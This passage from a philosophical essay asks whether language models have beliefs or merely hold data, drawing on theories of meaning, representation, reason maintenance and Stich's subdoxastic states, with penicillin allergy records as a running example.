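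By contrast, a program that chose each word based on the previous 999 would reproduce long passages, so it would be a sort of photocopier. Programs that use only the previous one or two words are borderline cases. One of them might print "Shakespeare wrote plays", but only because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". Nothing connects the first word directly to the last, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that longer sentences produced this way mean anything as a whole.

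These programs cannot join words into a new sentence. So Lederman and Mahowald imagine another program, which replaces each name in an existing sentence with a random one. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had thought it before, but it clearly means something. The new sentence gets part of its meaning from the text that supplied the name and part from the text that supplied the structure.

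They describe this program as causally sensitive to the structure of its input, and they offer a rough test for such sensitivity. The test is whether the output texts reliably have a given property when the input texts have it, and reliably lack it when the input texts lack it. The program passes when the property is grammatical structure.

Grammar alone does not make a language model's sentences meaningful, because a grammatical sentence can still make no sense. One of their examples is "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." They propose intelligibility as the test instead. Models trained on ordinary text nearly always write intelligible sentences, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish, so models seem to pass. A sentence can be meaningful without being true, as when a model says Shakespeare was born in 2023.

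If this account is right, it undermines a popular argument for machine belief, that models must understand what they write because so much of it is new and sensible. A new and sensible sentence could get its meaning entirely from the people who wrote the training text.

### Names for new things

New names are harder for the account to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give only true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no one in the training text had called him that, so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy.

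In a second task, a model has to draw a new picture with keyboard characters, name its parts, and describe it using those names. Even the things named do not exist until the model produces them. Lederman and Mahowald did not establish how reliably models could do this. They mostly asked what would follow if models had this ability. That assumption now looks safe, because models that write software constantly make up names for functions they have just written and use those names correctly elsewhere in the program.

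A bibliotechnist could try to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. One candidate is the people who rated the model's answers during training. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also coin names, and such models already seem to write meaningful text. Another candidate is the model's designers. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred to anything.

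The user is a more natural candidate, since they asked for the name. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a random process might happen to generate the same request, and that the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. Not everyone will share that intuition, and people's intentions can give meaning to the result of a process even when they don't foresee that result. If the owners of a boat decide to name it after whichever word a pin lands on in a dictionary, the word refers to the boat because of their decision. This explanation works less well for software, because someone who asks for a working program usually has no intentions about the names of its parts.

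Lederman and Mahowald think the bibliotechnist's best option is to appeal to the reader, whose understanding might give the words their meaning. But a reader can understand a sentence in the sand as easily as one on paper, so a theory that relies on readers has to explain why only the sentence on paper means anything.

If the new names do refer to something, the problem shows that copying from the training text cannot explain every meaningful thing a model writes. This alone does not show that models have beliefs. To argue that they do, Lederman and Mahowald point out that the simplest explanation of the model's behaviour is that it intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This is evidence of a real intention if interpretationism is true. On that view, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if treating it as a rational believer explains its behaviour well. Lederman and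 Mahowald think the argument extends to some other theories on which good explanations are evidence of mental states.

They therefore claim only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs. Someone who rejects it and similar theories can agree that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and conclude only that nobody has explained how. Millière and Buckner attribute another, less demanding explanation to the philosopher Jessica Pepp. Naming a new thing may require only a primitive ability to have it in mind, without full-blown beliefs or intentions.

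### Whether a model's words mean anything

A bibliotechnist could also deny that the new names refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that nothing a language model writes has meaning. They claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, which language models lack.

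Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume that this is what she means. Yet most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so her intention seems to fix the meaning of "bat". She does not have to think about this consciously. She has two concepts for one word, and it is enough that the concept of the animal led her to speak. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could have meant something else, and a speaker's intentions help to settle which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but is about footwear in Canadian English.

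On this view, a chart entry has a genuine meaning that a chatbot's output lacks. The nurse who typed the allergy entry meant something by it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a faithful copy keeps its author's meaning. When a chatbot prints the same sentence, they think readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning and compare it to what someone might read into a trail left by an ant. People can still learn from the chatbot's sentence, because the interpretation that best fits their question will often be true.

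One of their reasons for denying that models have intentions is mistaken. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the subject is animals or sport. This is true only of the list the model starts with. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) explains that each layer of the network revises a word's list using other words in the text. The network can therefore end up with different lists for "bat" in a sentence about caves and in one about baseball, which is at least a little like having two concepts for one word.

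Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general reasons are stronger. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in its numbers that would identify its data as language. They add that training only rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. But Levinstein and Herrmann's reply to Shanahan, that knowing a system's goal does not tell us what the system needs to achieve it, also applies to this argument. Representing Paris, for example, may help a system predict what people write about Paris.

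Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use the test of causal sensitivity to argue against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights and write the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns in text and not to its intelligibility.

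This objection is weaker than it looks. The example changes what the texts mean but leaves them intelligible to people who speak English*. A photocopier would also produce identical copies from identical pages of English and English*, and the copies would still be meaningful, though they would mean different things because they had different originals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can fairly insist that a photocopier keeps a whole text intact, whereas a model puts together new sentences. But the program that swaps names also puts together new sentences, and it is hard to believe that "Barack Obama was born in 1564" means nothing when that program prints it.

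Other philosophers question whether borrowing a word takes any special intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a case adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models get names from the same people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, who helped develop this theory of names, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Steffen Koch's reply that a model needs no such intention because its design already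 makes it continue the usage in its training text.

If Koch is right, a model's words have meaning, but that does not give the model any beliefs. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, accepts that the words are meaningful. But she holds that models lack original meaning, and she doubts that it makes sense to say they understand.

### What a model's inner states represent

Goldstein and Levinstein set aside the text that models produce and ask whether the models' activations represent the world. That question is separate from whether the text means anything. A person who knows no French could sound out French sentences from a page. We might wonder whether the sentences meant anything coming from that speaker, but we would not doubt that the speaker had beliefs.

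Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state represent something, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The state carries information about the thing it represents.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Relations among such states mirror relations among the things they represent.
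- A process of selection gave the state its job.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". It learned to produce mostly legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board. Probes of its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's moves changed to fit the new position, even when that position could not arise in a real game. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on games that began with one left out of its training, so it evidently had not just memorised games.

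Goldstein and Levinstein find evidence of mirrored structure in how GPT-3, trained only on text, handled colours. After seeing examples that matched reddish colours to numerical codes, it could work out codes for blues, which suggests that it had already learned how colours relate to one another.

The condition about selection matters because a representation must be capable of error. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs in response to flies and occasionally in response to bees. If the state simply meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers avoid this result by saying the state means "fly" because evolution preserved it for helping frogs catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar role in language models by keeping weights that improve predictions. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are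 not random, but they don't think this matters. Millière and Buckner are more cautious, because training a model to predict text might give its states only the function of tracking words. They mention an argument that later training on people's preferences can give some states the function of tracking the world.

The hospital chart meets these conditions much less well. An accurate entry carries information about the patient and can set off the pharmacy's warning. But it plays no part in reasoning until somebody reads it, and it is there because a nurse deliberately entered it rather than because a selection process shaped it to track allergies. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, and claim only that language models meet them to a greater degree.

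Some evidence points the other way. Some researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" have also failed to learn that B is A. It is also not obvious that Othello-GPT's activations are about Othello, because the model would have developed in the same way if its lists of moves had come from a different game with the same structure. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure alone cannot settle which of several things a state represents, and that a full theory needs other conditions too. One natural condition is where the lists came from. The content would then depend on facts outside the model, but so does the content of Alex's thought about quarks.

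Goldstein and Levinstein think a believer's representations must also guide its actions in a stable way. They find the evidence on that inconclusive, so they do not conclude that models have beliefs.

### Starting from conversation

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to begin with theories of representation. People knew they could use the word "Paris" to talk about Paris long before anyone had a theory of how words refer, and they are still surer of it than of any such theory. They argue likewise that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", it has said something about Paris, and a theory that implies otherwise is wrong. They infer that ChatGPT understands questions from the fact that it answers them, and from this that it has knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description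 of ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

They offer these inferences as evidence of a mind, not as a definition of one, which gives them an answer to the Chinese room argument. Suppose we find Jones standing over a corpse, holding a knife. We have good reason to suspect Jones, even though an innocent person could be found in the same position. Similarly, the possibility of a room that answers questions without understanding them does not show that real chatbots understand nothing. A sceptic needs to identify something that people have and the room lacks, and then show that chatbots lack it too.

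This is a good reply to the thought experiment on its own, but it relies heavily on people's ability to detect minds. Cappelen and Dever say that we are almost never wrong about this, since we do not think that trees are talking to us or that the pavement has beliefs. But until recently, almost everything that could hold a fluent conversation was a person, so our success with trees, dogs and pavements is little evidence of how well we would do with a machine trained on vast amounts of human writing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human.

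The experiments on Othello-GPT avoid this weakness because editing the model's activations changes the moves it predicts, regardless of how the model seems to observers. But they support a much smaller claim, that a model can track the state of a board that was never in its input.

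## What reasons and context add to a bare datum

A chart entry can be meaningful and still leave out nearly everything a doctor would want to know about it. A "Y" under "Penicillin allergy", for example, doesn't show when or why someone entered it. A doctor who saw the patient's hives can explain why the patient seems allergic. It may seem that this explanation makes the doctor's state a belief, and that a datum is a sort of belief without the explanation.

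### Plato's tie

The idea that truths need explanations to hold them in place goes back at least to Plato's *Meno* (in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Socrates imagines a guide who has never been to the town of Larisa but has a true opinion about which road leads there. Meno expects such a guide to go wrong sometimes. Socrates replies that a guide whose opinion is always right will always take the right road, so true opinion is as useful as knowledge. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more.

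Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move and would run away unless somebody fastened them. True opinions do good as long as they stay, he says, but they tend to escape from the soul until their owner ties them down. The tie is "causal reasoning" in Lamb's translation and "an account of the reason why" in the version in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a university handout. Once tied down, the opinions become knowledge and stay put.

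Plato uses the tie to separate knowledge from opinion, so it cannot also separate opinion from data. The guide who has never been to Larisa has an opinion without any account of why it is true. A signpost could also direct travellers along the same road without an account, and Plato does not explain in this passage how the guide differs from the signpost.

Records also have the opposite problem to the statues. Someone who holds an opinion without a reason may drop it as soon as a confident person disagrees, but an unexplained chart entry stays, sometimes for decades after it should have been removed.

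### Floridi's network of questions and answers

Luciano Floridi, who requires information to be true, developed Plato's idea into a theory of how information becomes knowledge. In *Semantic information and the network theory of account* (2010), he imagines an Oracle with no memory, who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands the right way. A Scribe records the results on a scroll: Berlin is not the capital of France, Berlin is in Germany, Germany is in Europe. Every entry is true, and the Scribe would be foolish not to rely on them. Floridi nevertheless denies that the Scribe knows any of it, because each entry depends only on a coin toss and none helps to explain any other.

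In his view, the entries need answers to the question "how come?" That question can be about a purpose, a history or a mechanism. The water in an electric kettle may be boiling because Mary would like some tea, because she filled the kettle and switched it on, or because current is heating the element and the steam has not yet tripped the switch that cuts it off.

Floridi models an explanation as a network. The piece of information to be explained is at one end, with its unanswered questions, and a source that can answer them is at the other. The answers usually travel through intermediaries such as witnesses, documents or databases, each with a capacity, which is the number of yes-or-no answers it could pass on. To keep the model simple, Floridi assumes that no intermediary adds, loses or repeats an answer. The network explains the information if and only if it delivers correct answers to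 all the questions.

Suppose that explaining the boiling kettle takes four answers:

1. Does Mary want tea?
2. Did she fill the kettle?
3. Did she switch it on?
4. Is current still flowing through the element?

A housemate who watched Mary can answer questions 2 and 3, and a light on the kettle settles question 4. That gives only three of the four answers needed, so the boiling water remains unexplained. Mary can answer questions 1 to 3, so with her and the light the explanation is complete, and nobody needs to ask the housemate. Floridi connects both results to the theorem that the most that can flow through any network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck.

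Floridi's theory has the odd consequence that the scroll could contain a complete explanation of why a kettle is boiling. Floridi allows people to break any "how come" question into yes-or-no questions, and he lists the Oracle among the possible sources of an explanation. The Scribe could therefore ask the Oracle whether the kettle is boiling because Mary wants tea, and keep asking such questions until the explanation was complete. The scroll would then be a much better record, but it would still have no beliefs about the kettle.

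Floridi would probably agree. On his theory, a person who knows something must hold both the information and the further information that a particular account explains it. He says that a textbook or Wikipedia contains knowledge, because it contains explained information. But he thinks that knowing seems to require understanding as well, and he concluded that the artificial agents of the time might hold knowledge without knowing anything. He allowed that a dog, by contrast, may know that the neighbour's cat is a nasty beast, because its memory of past encounters can serve as an implicit account. His theory therefore explains how a body of knowledge differs from a collection of truths, but it relies on understanding to distinguish a knower from a book, and it does not define understanding.

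### What a penicillin label leaves out

Missing explanations can do harm, as with penicillin allergy labels. CIDRAP's *Allergic to penicillin?* (2019), a news report on a medical review, estimates that 10% of the US population, or about 32 million people, have a documented penicillin allergy. According to the studies it describes, more than 95% of patients who report one are not truly allergic. AAAAI, an American society of allergy specialists, puts the figure at nine in ten among those who are formally evaluated.

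The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has published two versions of a similar statistic. CDC's *Is it Really a Penicillin Allergy?* puts true penicillin allergy at under 1% of the population, which would be up to a tenth of the people who report one. CDC's *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy* puts it at under 1% of the patients who report one, a much smaller group. Perhaps someone changed the group while shortening the statistic. The bare datum "under 1%" is nearly useless to a reader who does not know which group it is a percentage of.

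A penicillin allergy label can be wrong for several reasons. Washington State Department of Health's *Do You Really Have a Penicillin Allergy?* explains that people may mistake a side effect for an allergic reaction, or assume they are allergic because a relative is. Davis, in *CDC*, quotes the epidemiologist Katherine Fleming-Dutra on another error, in which a child gets a rash from a virus while taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and somebody blames the drug. Other labels were once correct but are now out of date, because about 80% of patients with the most familiar kind of penicillin allergy, in which the immune system makes antibodies against the drug, lose it within ten years.

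To judge how seriously to take an allergy label, a doctor has to ask about its history. Consult QD's *Does my patient need an allergy evaluation for penicillin allergy* describes PEN-FAST, a scoring rule that researchers developed with 622 patients who had undergone allergy testing. A reaction within the past five years scores two points. Anaphylaxis, angioedema (a type of swelling) or a severe skin reaction also scores two, and a reaction that needed treatment scores one. A doctor can't work out any of this from a "Y". The rule also gives two points to a reaction at an unknown time, so a missing date raises a patient's score as much as a recent reaction does.

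A little more detail can make an allergy label much less worrying. *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy*, a medical review, counts a patient as low risk if the only symptom was an upset stomach or the only evidence is a family history of the allergy. An entry that reads "vomited after amoxicillin, aged four, according to mother" would let the next doctor see at once that the risk is low. Like the dated diagnosis of lupus, it would also stay true if tests later ruled out the allergy.

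So context makes a record much more useful, but it is less clear that context has anything to do with belief. A doctor on a night shift might glance at the "Y", take the patient to be allergic and move on to the next bed. The doctor knows no more about the childhood reaction than the chart shows. The doctor's belief that the patient is allergic is therefore poorly supported, but the doctor still holds it, and would be surprised to hear that the patient took amoxicillin last month without any trouble.

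### A record that stores its reasons

One might object that a chart is an unfair test of reasons, since there they would only be further notes for someone to read. A computer program can use the reasons it stores. In 1979 Jon Doyle designed a program that records why each entry in a database is there, so that it can withdraw the entry when the reason fails. Researchers called it a truth maintenance system, though Doyle later preferred "reason maintenance system".

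Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified description of how it works. Each entry is either "in", meaning that the system currently holds it, or "out". A reason has the form

(*I*, *O*, *c*),

where *I* and *O* are lists of entries and *c* is the entry that the reason supports. The reason puts *c* in if everything on list *I* is in and everything on list *O* is out. If both lists are empty, *c* is a premise and needs no support. List *O* lets the system make assumptions, because it can hold an entry for as long as nothing on that list turns up.

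In the penicillin case, the staff could enter the childhood rash as a premise and add the reason

({rash after amoxicillin}, {negative allergy test}, allergic to penicillin).

The system should treat the patient as allergic because of the rash, unless a test comes back negative. Two more reasons make the pharmacy warning and the choice of a substitute drug depend on the allergy. If a test does come back negative, the staff add the result as a premise, and the system works out what it means for the allergy, the warning and the substitute drug.

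| Entry | What supports it | Before the test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash after amoxicillin | Premise | In | In |
| Negative allergy test | Nothing, then a premise | Out | In |
| Allergic to penicillin | The rash, if there is no negative test | In | Out |
| Warn the pharmacy | The allergy | In | Out |
| Use a substitute drug | The allergy | In | Out |

The rash stays in the record because the test did not disprove it. An entry would also stay if it had a second, independent reason. For example, if the laboratory had found that penicillin does not kill this patient's bacteria, the substitute drug would stay in the record, while the allergy and the warning would be removed.

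The system also guards against circular support. Suppose a hospital copies the allergy from a clinic's records, and the clinic later updates its records from the hospital's. The two records would then look like independent confirmation of the allergy. Doyle's system holds an entry only if it can trace a chain of reasons back to something that does not depend on that entry, so if each entry's only support is the other, the system holds neither.

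This is a better record than any ordinary chart. It also has part of a belief's functional role, because a single new fact leads to changes in everything that depended on the old one, without a clerk having to find each entry. Researchers in this field have long described such systems in terms of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* introduces its subject with the phrase "a belief state (or database)".

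But Doyle is clear that the meanings of the entries have no effect on how the program operates, and that they may stand for desires, rules or procedures as easily as for beliefs. The program cannot detect that "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" conflict unless another part of the system, or a person, marks the combination as a contradiction. The staff judged that a rash is some evidence of an allergy and that a negative test outweighs it, and the program only applied their judgement. By itself, then, the program has only improved the record. A larger system that worked out its own reasons and used the program to keep track of them would have a stronger claim to belief, but the claim would rest mostly on what the larger system did.

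Besides, stored reasons have to stop somewhere. In the example they stop at the rash, which is in the database because the patient's mother reported it. The staff could add that the mother has a good memory, but that would then be a premise with no reason given for it. If an entry needed a reason to count as a belief, no unsupported premise could be one, and every other belief would rest on things that nobody believed. People's reasons stop as well. A doctor looking at hives on an arm can usually give no reason for believing they are there except "I can see them."

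### Forgotten reasons

People mostly do not store the reasons for their beliefs, which is the most serious difficulty for the idea that beliefs need stored reasons. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made this argument in *Change in View* (1986), which contrasts two theories of how people should revise their beliefs. Under a foundations theory, people should keep track of their justifications and give up any belief that has lost its justification. Doyle's program is the standard example. Under a coherence theory, people may keep a belief until they have a positive reason to think their grounds for it were bad.

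Harman thought that people cannot and should not keep track of their reasons for every belief, as the foundations theory requires. Hardly anyone can remember how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and keeping the origin of every such fact would clutter the mind. If people had to drop every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs. Harman also drew on psychological experiments which, as Doyle reports, showed that people often keep a belief after its original evidence has been completely destroyed. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) adds that the same is true of irrational beliefs, since even sensible people form a good number of them and then forget where they came from.

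Doyle replied that a program need not imitate human psychology to be useful, which is true but does not help anyone who wants to know what human beliefs are. His other reply is more interesting. He points out that Harman's policy can itself be written as a reason:

({}, {this belief has been directly challenged}, this belief).

The system then holds the belief until someone challenges it. A foundations theory can therefore copy a coherence theory, but only by counting "nobody has objected" as a reason. That reason also supports keeping a mistaken penicillin allergy label that has gone unchallenged for thirty years. Hospitals largely follow Harman's policy with allergy labels, keeping the ones they have until something counts against them.

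Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, thought Harman had overlooked the simpler possibility that people acquire new reasons for old beliefs. Feldman had forgotten how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians, and that nobody had corrected him lately when he mentioned the governor. Those facts now justified his belief, whatever had justified it at first.

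This seems right about many ordinary beliefs, and it explains why the night-shift doctor may not be unreasonable. Hospital charts are generally reliable, so a doctor who knows this has a reason to believe what they say without knowing the history of each entry. But that reason is only as good as the reliability of that kind of entry. A doctor who learns that nine out of ten penicillin labels are wrong can no longer justify believing one merely because it is in the chart, though caution may still justify acting on it until someone tests the patient.

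Feldman accepted that people sometimes have no new reasons for a belief. If he believed that it would be sunny for the family picnic on Sunday, but had neither a forecast nor any reason to trust himself about the weather, the belief would be unjustified, though he still called it a belief. He and Harman disagree about which beliefs people are entitled to keep, but both assume that people can have beliefs without remembering any reasons for them. This greatly weakens the proposal that the chart fails to hold beliefs because it lacks reasons.

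A defender of the proposal could make the weaker claim that believers have reasons without storing them as separate items. Doyle discusses an example from Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher who sided with Harman. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then stops believing that it is raining. If they also stop believing that Oscar is wearing his hat, the rain was their reason for believing it, and if they still believe it, they had some other reason. Their reasons can be identified by which beliefs they would give up if they lost another, so they don't need to store a separate record of them.

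Doyle doubted that this would take a computer less work than storing the reasons, since the machine would still have to update the information about which beliefs to give up first. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them matters less than it seemed. The example still suggests that having a reason is a matter of how a person's beliefs would change together, and a doctor can have reasons of that kind without being able to recite them. A chart's entries do not change together unless somebody has programmed it to withdraw dependent ones.

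### What language models retain of their sources

Language models resemble Harman's forgetful believers more than they resemble Doyle's program. Training on a sentence changes the weights without recording where the sentence came from, and later training changes the same weights again, so nobody can simply look up the origin of what a model has learned.

Researchers can try to trace a fact that a model produces back to its training text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) estimated which training passages had done most to make a model with 8 billion weights produce a given fact. Many of the most influential passages did not state the fact. Some had only made the model more likely to produce common names or the right type of answer. An ordinary search for matching words was better at finding passages that did state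 the fact. The most influential passages and those stating the fact overlapped more as models got bigger and trained on more text. Similarly, what caused a person to believe something may be quite different from anything that supports it.

Another approach is to keep the training text and search it. Liu and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace to do this for a family of models whose developers have published their training data. Within seconds, it searches trillions of words for passages that exactly match parts of a model's answer. This is useful for checking an answer, but a match does not prove that the model learned the claim from that passage. The provenance is also stored in the archive rather than in the model.

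A model can retain roughly when it learned a fact, even if nobody set out to make it do so. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger trained a small Llama model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A linear probe of the model's activations could then tell whether it had learned about something early or late, with about 90% accuracy, even for things not used to train the probe. With some further training, the model could itself report the stage at which it had learned about something, with about 80% accuracy. People can often do the same, as when someone is sure they heard a story recently but has no idea who told it.

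Many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they find, so the source is in the text the instance is working from and the weights need not retain it. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to store sources in the weights by giving each training document an identifier and teaching models to name the right one when answering a question, without searching. Adding the identifier to the end of each document did not work very well on its own. The models cited more accurately when training also restated each fact in several ways and included practice in going from the source to the fact as well as from the fact to the source.

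A model with this training can name its source, but the source may not be its reason for stating the fact. In Doyle's program, removing a discredited document would also remove every entry that depended on it alone. Learning to produce a fact and an identifier together does not require the fact to depend on the document in this way, so the model might keep stating the fact after learning that the document was forged. Similarly, people sometimes remember exactly which newspaper they read something in and still believe it after the paper has printed a retraction.

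## How beliefs are used in reasoning and action

Someone who believes that the corner shop is shut today can use that belief in many ways, even if they have forgotten who told them. They may walk to the supermarket instead, or cook something that needs no milk. If their sister works at the shop, they may guess that she is free for lunch. If a friend says they bought bread there today, they will wonder whether the friend is mistaken. They do not have to work out any of these responses in advance.

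A database row that records the shop's opening hours has far fewer effects. A query about Monday returns whatever the Monday cell contains. A programmer can also use the row to hide the shop on a map when it's closed, but somebody has to think of and write each such connection. The hospital's allergy database works the same way. Suppose a company starts selling amoxicillin mixed with a second drug under a new brand name, and nobody adds that name to the database's list of penicillins. The database won't raise a warning when someone prescribes the mixture to a patient with a "Y". A doctor who believes the patient is allergic and reads the ingredients on the packet will prescribe a different drug.

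Many philosophers see this as a central difference between a belief and a stored datum.

### Subdoxastic states

Human minds also hold information that works more like the database. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) noted that native speakers can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical but usually cannot explain how. Their minds presumably store information about grammar and use it to judge the sentence. Stich called the states that store such information subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below belief". They help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

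Vision provides more examples. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When part of one copy was shifted sideways, people saw that part floating in front of or behind the rest, but could not say why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, yet it would be odd to say that they had beliefs about the positions of dots on their retinas. In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found that photograph more attractive without noticing what was different.

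Stich thought beliefs have two features that these states lack. One is access, meaning that a cooperative adult who believes something can normally say so when asked, and becomes aware of the belief when considering the question. Nobody can do this with the rules of their grammar, which is why linguists find those rules so hard to write down.

The other feature is inferential integration, which means that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule governs English, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If the linguist comes to believe that the rule does govern English, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But the part of the linguist's mind that processes speech may have stored the same rule since childhood without leading them to that conclusion. Subdoxastic states like this one can also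 be produced in only a few ways. Someone could come to believe that a dot had shifted on their left retina because a scientist told them so, but testimony could not put their visual system into the state that registers such a shift.

The photographs show why access alone would be a poor test of belief. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so the information was nearly accessible. But Stich thought such a question would create a new belief rather than reveal an old one. Before hearing it, a man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger in one photograph would not have concluded that several features were larger.

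Gilbert Harman argued in *Thought* (1973) that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. Because he thought inference relates beliefs to one another, he concluded there was some reason to count even retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich agreed that perception might involve inference, but dropped the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. This seems the better choice, because otherwise we would need a new word for the states that people can report and reason with freely. On Stich's view, finding something like inference in a computer is not enough to show that it has beliefs.

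Stich ended by wondering why access and integration go together. The philosopher Declan Smithies, in a blog post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines cases in which a state has only one of them. In one, a person would consciously judge that the grammatical rule holds, and believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but never draws the conclusion. Smithies says this person is irrational, and infers that they believe the rule. In the other, a person concludes that Chomsky is mistaken, but has no inclination to judge that the rule holds when they consider it. Smithies thinks this person should not have drawn the conclusion, and so does not believe the rule. If both verdicts are right, conscious access rather than integration makes a state a belief.

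The second verdict is less secure than the first. If someone drew the right conclusions from a rule on every subject where it applied, other people would probably say that the person believed the rule but had trouble noticing that they did. And if belief does require conscious judgement, no test of how a machine's states combine could show that it believes anything.

The two features might also have a common cause. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech and planning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that language models have something similar. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the finding as a reportable set of representations in a band of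 middle layers. If this is right, a model could have states that are both reportable and widely usable, although that would not show that it experiences anything.

### How well people's beliefs connect

A strict requirement of integration would exclude many human beliefs. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, points out that many people cannot think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", but could easily spell "deny" if asked. They have the information but cannot retrieve it from the word's ending. In another of his examples, Ben hears that roadworks have closed the bridge he drives over to work. He tells everyone he will take the long way round, but then sets off for the bridge at the usual time.

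Marley-Payne distinguishes a strong requirement, that a belief be integrated with all of its holder's other beliefs, from a weak one, that it be integrated with enough of them. He rejects the strong requirement because hardly any state would meet it. The weak one is more plausible, but it may count more states as beliefs than its defenders want. Ben's tendency to drive to the bridge, for example, is connected to some of his other plans and desires. He takes his dry cleaning with him because the cleaner's is on the old route, and he will make a detour if he wants a bagel. Neil Levy, writing about unconscious bias, calls states that connect in this limited way "patchy endorsements" and denies that they are beliefs. Marley-Payne replies that the views people sincerely state are patchy too, and prefers to count any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action as a belief.

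In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini describes a dilemma. If beliefs have to be well integrated, people have fewer of them than we normally suppose. If they don't, it is hard to say how believing differs from imagining or from accepting something for a practical purpose. A child pretending to be an elephant works out what an elephant would do next, but only within the game. A lawyer may reason from a client's innocence at work and ignore it at home. Bergamaschi Ganapini proposes that beliefs differ from these other states in what happens when their holder detects some irrationality in them.

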